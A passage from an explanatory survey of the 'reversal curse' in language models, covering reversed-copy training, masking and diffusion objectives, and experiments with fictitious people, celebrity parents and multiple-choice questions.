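| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100 | 100 | 79.2 |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole names | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without reversed copies, the model failed even though it had seen 5,000 pairs in both directions. Wang and Sun's transformer succeeded with fewer than 5,000 entities when each had a single embedding, but failed when names had two tokens. Name length may therefore be the obstacle here too.

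Word-by-word reversal turns the forward sentence into "b42 b54 feature a has a64 a12". This trains the model to go from the second entity to the first, but both names are backwards, unlike in the test question. If the names stay intact, the reversed copy is "b54 b42 feature a has a12 a64". The test question, "b54 b42 is a feature of", starts with the same name and has the same answer. The model only has to learn that "feature a has" and "is a feature of" mean the same thing, which the 5,000 two-way pairs demonstrate.

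The same principle applies to longer answers. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of fictitious people. When the training sentences gave the name first, the model could not produce any names from descriptions. Adding copies of the sentences with the word order reversed but the names intact raised its accuracy to 89.7%. When the training sentences gave the description first and the model had to produce it from the name, the same method reached only 6% because it scrambled the descriptions. Reversing the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens, long enough to contain most of a description, raised this to 70%.

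Training on reversed copies teaches a model to predict a name from all the text that precedes it in the copy, which may be more than a question provides. One test used 100,000 invented biographies that each began with the person's name, so the reversed copies put the name after all the details. A model trained this way, with names kept intact, recalled 99% of full names when given all six details, but none when given only the birth date.

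### Hiding tokens instead of reordering them

Masking hides some tokens of a sentence and trains the model to predict them from the rest. A model with bidirectional attention can use context on both sides of a hidden token, so hiding "fox" in "fox → lamp" trains it to predict "fox" from "lamp".

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* compared next-token prediction with filling in hidden spans of text in GLM, a language model that supports both objectives. The models trained on sentences that gave a fictitious person's name before the description, and then had to name the person from the description. The 2-billion- and 10-billion-parameter versions both scored 0% after training with next-token prediction, but 88% and 74% respectively after training to fill in hidden spans. Since the model and the facts were the same, the difference must come from the objective.

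The paper then adapted the idea to Llama, which normally attends only to earlier tokens, in a method called BICO. During fine-tuning, BICO does the following:

- It lets every position attend to later tokens as well. Llama has never encountered a token at a positive distance, so BICO encodes a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind.
- It replaces 15% of the tokens with padding, which the other positions ignore, and computes the loss only on those tokens.
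- It uses ordinary next-token prediction in half of the training steps, because otherwise the model loses some of its ability to write fluent continuations.

At test time the model still generates text from left to right. BICO raised the reverse accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama from 0% to 68%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter version to 72%.

Training the model to also predict masked input tokens did not work when the description came before the name in training and the model had to produce the description from the name. The correct description became more probable, but exact matches hardly increased. The paper suggests that pretrained models treat a person as having many descriptions, although names and descriptions match one to one in these data. The masking rate may also contribute, because hiding 15% of the tokens independently almost never hides a whole description. This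 can't be the full explanation, because GLM hides consecutive spans and also failed.

### Predicting in every order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, gave a more general account of what these methods have in common. As the example of digit products illustrates, the true probability of a sequence comes out the same forwards and backwards. For two tokens:

log p(x₁, x₂) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) = log p(x₂) + log p(x₁ | x₂)

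Next-token prediction trains a network on the terms of the first sum, but the loss does not require the network's estimates of the other terms to be consistent with them. The tokens in a sequence of length D can be predicted in D! orders. A model has the factorization curse if it gives the sequence a different probability when predicting the tokens in some order other than the one it was trained on.

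To address the reversal curse, Kitouni and colleagues train on all token orders by masking each example at a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With suitable weights, the loss for predicting the masked tokens equals the average next-token loss over all orders.

Varying the masking rate helps when names have several tokens. Training on the reverse question requires examples in which one name is completely hidden and the other completely visible. If both names have five tokens, a fixed rate of 15% produces such an example about once in 30,000, while a uniformly drawn rate produces one about once in 2,800.

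They compared the objectives on a version of the symbolic reverse task with two-token names:

| Objective | Forward accuracy | Reverse accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction with token-by-token reversed copies | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masking at a varying rate | 100% | 100% |

A model could pass this test by treating every relation as symmetric, so the experiments also used chains of three entities, A → B → C. A model that ignores direction can't distinguish A from C when answering a question about B. Training on reversed copies with intact names caused this confusion when the copies had no markers showing that they were reversed, and 44% of the answers went in the wrong direction. The toy code would have the same problem, since "fox → lamp" reversed is "lamp → fox", which looks like a false forward statement.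 Adding markers around the reversed text fixed the problem. Models trained with a varying masking rate scored 100% in both directions without markers.

Random masking can also leave a single detail visible, which reversed biographies don't do. On 10,000 invented biographies, the varying-rate model recalled 68% of full names from the birth date alone. Its reverse accuracy was still improving long after its forward accuracy had reached 100%. Learning every order is harder than learning one. The benefit was smaller on Wikipedia passages, where a model with 100 million parameters scored 7.9% on reverse questions, compared with 4.3% for next-token prediction. Its forward score was lower, at 11% compared with 14%.

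### Why masked diffusion models can reverse

Masked diffusion language models also train by masking at a varying rate. To generate text, they start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several steps, in any order. The usual explanation for their better answers to reversed questions is that masking trains both conditionals, p(lamp | fox) and p(fox | lamp).

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that this explanation is incomplete. Masking the animal in the forward sentence gives "? → lamp", with the missing animal to the left of the object. In the reverse question, "lamp ← ?", the missing animal is to the right. The model never trains on this order, so training on the first form doesn't automatically help with the second.

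The paper closes the gap for a one-layer model in which position affects how strongly one token attends to another but not what the token contributes. The contribution of "lamp" to the logit of "fox" at the hidden position is then

α · Y[lamp, fox]

Here α is the hidden position's attention to "lamp". Y is a table like the one in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, with a row for each input token and a column for each possible answer. Reversing the sentence changes α but not Y.

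When the model restores "fox" in "? → lamp", "lamp" is an input, so its row in the table changes. If p is the current probability of "fox", the gradient raises Y[lamp, fox] by at least α(1 − p) times the learning rate and lowers every other entry in the row. Under next-token prediction, that row doesn't change.

**Routing.** The reverse question can use this entry only if its hidden position also attends to "lamp". Many current models encode position with RoPE, which rotates the vectors used to compute attention scores by angles that depend on the distance between the tokens. If "lamp" is on the other side, the rotation goes the other way. Under certain assumptions about how the vectors vary, the average correlation between the forward and reverse attention scores is at least

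(2/D) Σₛ cos(2Δθₛ)

where D is the length of the vectors, Δ is the distance to "lamp", and θₛ is the rotation per position in each of the D/2 pairs of coordinates. With the standard values of θₛ, this bound is at least 0.337 for distances up to 50 and the three vector lengths tested. The paper acknowledges that nobody has established the assumptions for practical models. The result also concerns scores before the softmax, where other tokens compete for attention. ALiBi, another encoding, only adds a constant to each score that depends on the distance, so the correlation is exactly 1.

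**Training.** The last step combines the two. Let p_f and p_r be the probabilities the model gives to all possible answers in the forward and reverse arrangements, and let e be the vector with a 1 for "fox" and 0 elsewhere. For the row of "lamp", the dot product of the gradients of the two losses is

α_f α_r (p_f − e)·(p_r − e)

The dot product of the two vectors is always positive because both are negative in the coordinate for "fox" and positive in all the others. So a small enough step on this row that lowers the forward loss also lowers the reverse loss.

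Suppose there are four possible answers, each with probability 0.25, and a third of the hidden position's attention weight is on "lamp" in both arrangements. The dot product is then (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/9 ≈ 0.083. One forward training step with a learning rate of 1 raises the reverse probability of "fox" from 0.25 to about 0.27, counting only the change in lamp's row. In the earlier four-token example, next-token prediction left it at 0.25.

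### Tests of the theory

The paper trained one-layer models on sequences that contained a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner somewhere to the right, and zeros in all other places. Given the uppercase letter on the left, a model had to restore the lowercase one on the right, an order absent from its training. A next-token model scored 0%. The masked diffusion models' scores depended on how they encoded position:

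| Position encoding | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned vector added to each token's embedding | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

All of them scored at least 97% in the forward direction. This is strong evidence for the theory, because only the encoding changed and the results followed the order it predicts. With the learned vectors, a token's contribution depends on its position, so the two arrangements no longer share an entry in Y.

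The test contains no relation, however, so ignoring order doesn't lower a model's score. In the one-layer theory, Y[lamp, fox] also raises the logit of "fox" in the false statement "lamp → ?". The paper states that the theory doesn't explain how a model learns what an inverse relation means, or when it will wrongly reverse a statement.

Large models show the same advantage. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.3% forwards and 81.5% in reverse after fine-tuning on one direction of a set of facts from the T-REx dataset. Dream, another diffusion model, scored 83% forwards but only 35% in reverse, possibly because its training had started from the weights of a next-token model. Three next-token models scored below 3% in reverse on the same facts.

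### Which prediction the reverse answer needs

A next-token model can get similar training without any change to its attention. In *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) put a masked copy of a text in the prompt and trained the model to write out the original. In the toy code, the model is given "? → lamp" and must write "fox → lamp", so "lamp" is already in the input when it predicts "fox". They found that this masked fine-tuning made ordinary language models resistant to the reversal curse and closed the gap with diffusion models.

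Coda-Forno and colleagues compared it with masked language modelling, in which a model with bidirectional attention restores hidden tokens directly. They trained small transformers from scratch on Simple Reversal, the earlier held-out pair test with 1,000 entities and 20 relations. On the other datasets, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for masked language modelling and Gemma-3 (4 billion parameters) for the other objectives. The Nonsense dataset has 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The Celebrity dataset uses the fictitious people created by Berglund and colleagues.

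| Reverse accuracy | Simple Reversal | Nonsense | Celebrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Masked language modelling | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Either masking method, source never hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same advantage over next-token prediction appeared on a fourth dataset, a hierarchy of invented categories. The gap between the two masking methods on Nonsense and Celebrity could be due to the models, which differ in size and pretraining as well as in objective. BERT was trained with 15% of the tokens hidden throughout and still scored 86.4%, so a fixed masking rate isn't always an obstacle.

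In the runs in the last row, the model could still restore the relation or the target, but "fox" was always visible, and accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets. In masked fine-tuning, the model still had to write "fox" in the second copy, but it could copy the word from the first. To answer in reverse, then, the model needs practice producing the source when only the target and the relation identify it.

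Training a model to predict the source wasn't always enough on Simple Reversal. Masked fine-tuning had some success in every setup that sometimes hid the source, but masked language modelling succeeded reliably only when it hid both the source and the target. These results support the idea that training on "? → lamp" doesn't by itself explain success on "lamp ← ?".

The same limit applies to forward questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on forward facts, hiding only the source and the relation. When they then hid the target, the model never filled it in correctly, so seeing the target as input in every training example had not taught the model to produce it as an answer.

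This may help explain why He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found that diffusion models have the reversal curse too. They trained LLaDA on facts about real parents and children, and about companies and their chief executives, stated in one direction. It correctly answered 92% of the forward questions about parents, but 46.7% or 24.9% of the reverse questions, depending on the wording. For companies, it scored 83.7% forwards and below 0.4% in reverse.

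But only the first stage of this training hid random tokens, and it made just three passes through the data. The second stage made 50 passes through questions and answers and hid only the answers, so the model practiced only the forward direction. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against masking itself. The second stage doesn't explain why scores were so much lower for companies than for parents, a gap that He and colleagues attribute to imbalanced data.

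Their remedy hides whole names and adds reversed facts for 200 pairs, along with exercises that state a fact and ask for the inverse relation. Reverse scores rose only from 46.7% to 49.8% for parents and from under 0.4% to under 3% for companies, so the 200 examples evidently did not teach the model a general rule for inverting the other facts.

### One stored fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined how their successful models store the two directions of a fact. They took vectors from the MLP layers at the point where the model predicts the missing entity, once for the forward question and once for the reverse. If the model used one representation for both, these vectors should be more alike than vectors from unrelated facts.

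Averaged over 20 facts, the cosine distance between the vectors for a fact and its reverse stayed large in both kinds of model. With masked language modelling, the reverse fact was about as distant as an unrelated one. The vectors for the same fact with and without a hidden token were much closer together.

The vectors for a fact and its reverse could be far apart but still related in a regular way, such as by a fixed offset shared by all facts. To look for such a relationship, researchers subtracted the reverse fact's vector from the forward fact's vector, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of differences apart. When the model had been trained with masked fine-tuning, the classifier did no better than chance if the different facts were unrelated or had the same relation. When the model had been trained with masked language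 modelling, the classifier had trouble mainly if the different facts had the same source.

They conclude that the results fit two separately stored entries better than one shared fact, but acknowledge that a linear classifier can't rule out a nonlinear link. The two measures also conflict, since the distances show more grouping of entries by source after masked fine-tuning, while the classifier suggests more after masked language modelling.

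Even a network that used the same weights for both directions could produce these results. In the earlier quarter-turn example, one matrix and its transpose handle both directions, yet the vectors for fox and lamp are at right angles, as unrelated vectors typically are in many dimensions. The bilinear structure that Kim and colleagues found in their successful models has this form. Distances between vectors are therefore evidence against a shared representation of the fact, but they can't show whether the weights are shared. Editing one direction and checking the other, as Kim and colleagues did, would test that better.

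The models had at least learned more than that two entities belong together, because they gave the source only when it fit the relation. When Coda-Forno and colleagues gave them statements to complete that the source would make false, such as "glon are more dangerous than ?", they never answered with the source, "femp".

### Whether the model learns to invert

A model that has learned to invert facts should be able to invert a new fact after training on it only by next-token prediction. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text and their reversed copies, then fine-tuned it on facts about new fictitious people. After ordinary fine-tuning, it named none of the people from their descriptions, compared with 78.3% when fine-tuning also included reversed copies.

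Reversed pretraining therefore did not teach the model to invert new facts. Only 5% of the reversed pretraining text kept names intact, so a better version of the method might have transferred more. But the result agrees with the 0% scores when the source is never hidden. In both cases, the reverse answer depended on training with that particular pair.

Objectives that also predict the input mainly train the reverse direction. The forward sentence is enough for this because it contains both entities, and either can serve as the target. From other pairs, the model learns to apply this training to differently worded questions, for example that "feature a has" in reversed text has the same answer as "is a feature of". This is real generalisation, but it starts from an already trained association from the object to the animal. Wang and Sun's transformer with one embedding per entity is better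 evidence of learned inversion, since it ranked most held-out sources first without being trained to predict them from their targets.

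## The reversal curse in pretrained language models

Pretraining text states many facts in both orders, so a large language model has had far more opportunity to learn that relations are reversible than a small transformer trained on an invented mapping. It still fails to reverse a new fact that it learns in only one order.

### Invented people and reversed instructions

For their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious people and paired them at random, so the facts form an arbitrary bijection. The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such statements are reversible. With 30 paraphrases of each statement, the training set had 3,600 documents.

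After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) answered newly worded questions as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50% is partly due to the marking, which required an exact match, and descriptions are harder to match than names.

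Berglund and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the inverse too weakly to produce the right answer. They compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. Across four sizes of GPT-3 with three runs each, none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. Each comparison covered only 30 names, so it could have missed a small gain. But in 11 of the 12 runs the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, so there is no sign of a weak inverse. Different training settings and a larger set of 40,000 documents did not help, and a Llama model failed in the same way.

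Berglund and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to a held-out pair test. They wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs and turned each into an instruction to give that answer when asked that question. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, which showed the model how to apply such instructions. On the other 100 questions, Llama models with up to 30 billion parameters scored above 80% when the instructions mentioned the question first, but below 7% when they mentioned the answer first, which the researchers attribute to chance.

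Fine-tuning is a short final stage of training, so these results might not apply to facts learned in pretraining. Two other studies from 2023, both summarised by Berglund and colleagues, suggest that they do. Grosse and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affects a model's output, on pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Texts with A before B had far more influence on whether a model continued A with B than texts with B before A did. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models from scratch on invented facts and found that the models failed completely at inverse search, which means identifying a subject from a stored fact about it. According to *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Allen-Zhu and Li also found that writing out a chain of thought did not solve the problem.

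### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts without any fine-tuning. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities from IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs, such as Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. They then asked for a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though they counted at least one correct answer in ten attempts as a success.

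The two percentages refer to different sets of questions. GPT-4 had already answered all 1,573 pairs correctly from child to parent, so its accuracy on them was 100% in that direction and 33% from parent to child. Selecting pairs this way favours the child-to-parent direction, because it leaves out any fact that GPT-4 knew only from parent to child.

GPT-4 may also have avoided some questions about private individuals. Llama-1 models that weren't trained to refuse questions showed the same pattern, so refusals can't fully explain it. A better explanation may be that texts about celebrities mention the celebrity first. Berglund and colleagues suspect this, but they couldn't examine GPT-4's training data and regard the experiment as tentative evidence.

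### When the fact is in the prompt

GPT-3 models could reverse a single fact in the prompt almost perfectly, as could the small transformers that Zhu and colleagues trained for this purpose. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by putting the whole set of documents about fictitious people in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the model had to find the relevant fact before reversing it. They then gave the model a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, which the prompt did not list as options. The correct name had the highest probability almost every time.

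After fine-tuning on the same documents, the model's accuracy was close to zero, although guessing would have given 25%. It always selected names that had been answers in training, whatever the description. The 24-layer network of Zhu and colleagues also did worse than guessing, probably for the same reason.

A model that has the documents in its prompt can also write out the reversed facts for use as training data. When Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues added such inferences to the fine-tuning data, the model did about as well as with the documents in the prompt. But this trains the model on the reversals of those particular facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, a similar method did not measurably improve performance on a second set of facts for which the researchers had not generated inferences.

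Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, modelled on real animals and objects. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which helps it infer that eagles are birds. The invented families of Kim and colleagues provide similar indirect evidence for reversals, but a random code provides none.

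### When the answer is among the choices

Multiple-choice questions can hide the reversal curse. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the same kind of facts about fictitious people. They then asked open questions, scored by how many words of the correct answer appeared in the response, and questions with four choices. The results for Llama-3-8B were typical:

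| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | Description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9% | 28.1% |

In the second row, the choices raise the score on the reverse question from 2.7% to 78.3%. In the third row, they lower the score on a question in the trained direction to almost the 25% expected from guessing.

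Lin, Fu and colleagues explain both results by the models' tendency to start from names. They asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, and in at least 70% of cases the fact began with a name. If the name came before the description in training, the model can recall the description for each of the four names and pick the name whose description matches. If the description came first, starting from a name requires the reversal that the model can't do. One model, asked to identify the composer of an underwater symphony, attached the description to the wrong name and chose that name.

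On this explanation, the model answers the reverse question by looking up each choice in the forward direction, just as one can invert a mapping by scoring every candidate. The results of Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues support this. Their experiment also limited the answer to four names, but the names were not in the prompt, so the model couldn't start from them and failed. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't exact.

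The same explanation may apply to the multiple-choice results in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. That benchmark takes facts from Wikipedia and defines the subject as the entity mentioned first. A reverse question gives the object and lists four subjects, so a model that has stored only the forward direction can check each subject. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that the model has learned an association from the object to the subject.

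### Current models, with and without reasoning

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is also the broadest recent test of open-ended questions. It covers 2,150 facts and 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A model counts as knowing a fact in one direction if it usually answers two different wordings of the question correctly. Without reasoning, GPT-5 scored about 9 points lower on reverse questions than on direct ones.

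When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its score rose by about 12 points on direct questions and 19 points on reverse ones. This brought both scores to well over 90% and reduced the gap to 2 points. Reasoning did not narrow the gap in the smaller Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to reason and were only prompted to think step by step.

These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 33% from 2023, because questions about celebrities' parents involve much more obscure people. They also do not show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the 13 models that did no worse on reverse questions, but it failed completely on the reversals when *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* fine-tuned it on Berglund and colleagues' fictitious people. It probably did well on the Wikipedia facts because its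 pretraining data stated many of them in both orders.

Reasoning helped much less with the invented facts. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its memory before answering, then tested it on 30 people whose descriptions had never come before their names in training. They had also trained it to output these names without a description, to make sure it could produce them at all. In one successful attempt, the model looked for a free-diver by recalling more than a dozen people and rejecting those whose descriptions did not fit, going from name to description each time, as in training. Accuracy rose above zero but stayed well below what the model achieved with the documents in its prompt, partly because it often made mistakes when checking its memory.

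Reasoning can also help with real facts in ways that don't involve reversal. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy on one set of factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because it gave the model more computation before it answered. Recalling related facts helped further. They did not compare the two directions, but well-known people and places have many related facts that could lead a model to the answer, while a fictitious person with a single description has none.

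No one appears to have published a test of this kind on the models released since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

### How real facts differ from a random code

Ordinary text has none of the controls of a random-code experiment, in which the researcher decides the order in which the model sees each pair, gives every item one partner, and usually shows all pairs equally often.

If the direction of the gap comes from the training text, it should depend on which person the text is about. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, tested this with facts about real parents and children. They had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters pick a given parent's child from a list of 64 names, and combined the models' scores. One method measured the probability of each child's name after "[parent]'s child is". The other measured the probability of the parent's name after "[child]'s parent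 is", for each child on the list.

The second method did better when the child was the famous one, with 87.9% correct compared with about 74% for the first. The first did better when the parent was the famous one, so neither direction of the relation is always worse. This fits Berglund and colleagues' suspicion about texts on celebrities, although Seo and Lim did not count how often each order appears in the training data.

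**Frequency.** The first method also favors names that are more probable whatever the question. Given the parent Susana Dosamantes, it chose Diego Luna over the correct answer, Paulina Rubio, because his name was more probable to begin with. Seo and Lim corrected for this by subtracting the logarithm of the name's probability when the prompt doesn't mention the parent. If a model's probabilities were consistent, Bayes' rule would make the corrected first method rank the children exactly as the second one does. The figure of about 74% already includes this correction, so a large difference remains. Some of it may come from errors in estimating p(child), but a difference is also expected from the factorization curse that Kitouni and colleagues describe.

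Rare facts are harder to recall in either direction. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references improved with model size and with how often a topic appeared in the training data. A question about a celebrity's little-known parent may therefore be hard both because the parent's name is rare and because of the question's direction.

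A reverse question can have several right answers. A parent may have several children, for example, so Seo and Lim accepted any of them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* instead adds details until only one answer fits. If several films premiered at the same festival, the reverse question also names the director. This makes the question fair, but the model may then identify the film from the director, so the benchmark may underestimate how hard it is to go from the festival alone to the film.

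### Which explanations have tests in pretrained models?

In pretrained models, as in small transformers, training in one direction leaves accuracy in the other near zero, having the fact in the prompt removes the problem, and longer names make reversal harder. The evidence on name length is the weakest of the three and comes from the Llama experiment with identity examples, in which Ma and colleagues had far less success with long names than with short numbers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the splitting of names into pieces among the proposed reasons why diffusion models still have reversal failures, but does not test this directly.

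The explanations behind these findings have received uneven attention:

| Explanation from small models | Evidence in pretrained models |
| --- | --- |
| The model never practises predicting the source from the target | Strong: reversed copies and masking during fine-tuning raise reverse accuracy well above zero |
| The two directions use separate weights | Indirect: edits to a fact rarely carry over to its reverse |
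| Gradient descent can fill in the inverse if identity examples link the entities | One experiment: nearly 40% accuracy in Llama |
| The model has seen too few pairs in both orders | Evidence against it as the only cause: pretraining supplies a great many |
| The model represents an entity differently as a subject and as an answer | No known direct test |
| Updates to one entity disturb others | No known direct test |

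The success of reversed copies and masking doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, because practice in the reverse direction would help under any of them. GPT-3.5's ability to invert simple functions doesn't show this either, since the model could do so with arithmetic learned in pretraining.

Wang and Sun's transformer learned to reverse held-out facts with 2,500 entities, as long as each had a single embedding. A pretrained model has seen far more entities, with facts about many of them in both orders, yet it can't reverse a new fact about a fictitious person. This makes their proposal about names more plausible, because real names usually span several tokens. A direct test would be to fine-tune a pretrained model on forward facts alone, once with single-token names and once with longer ones. If the model still failed with single-token names, name length could not be the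 main cause.
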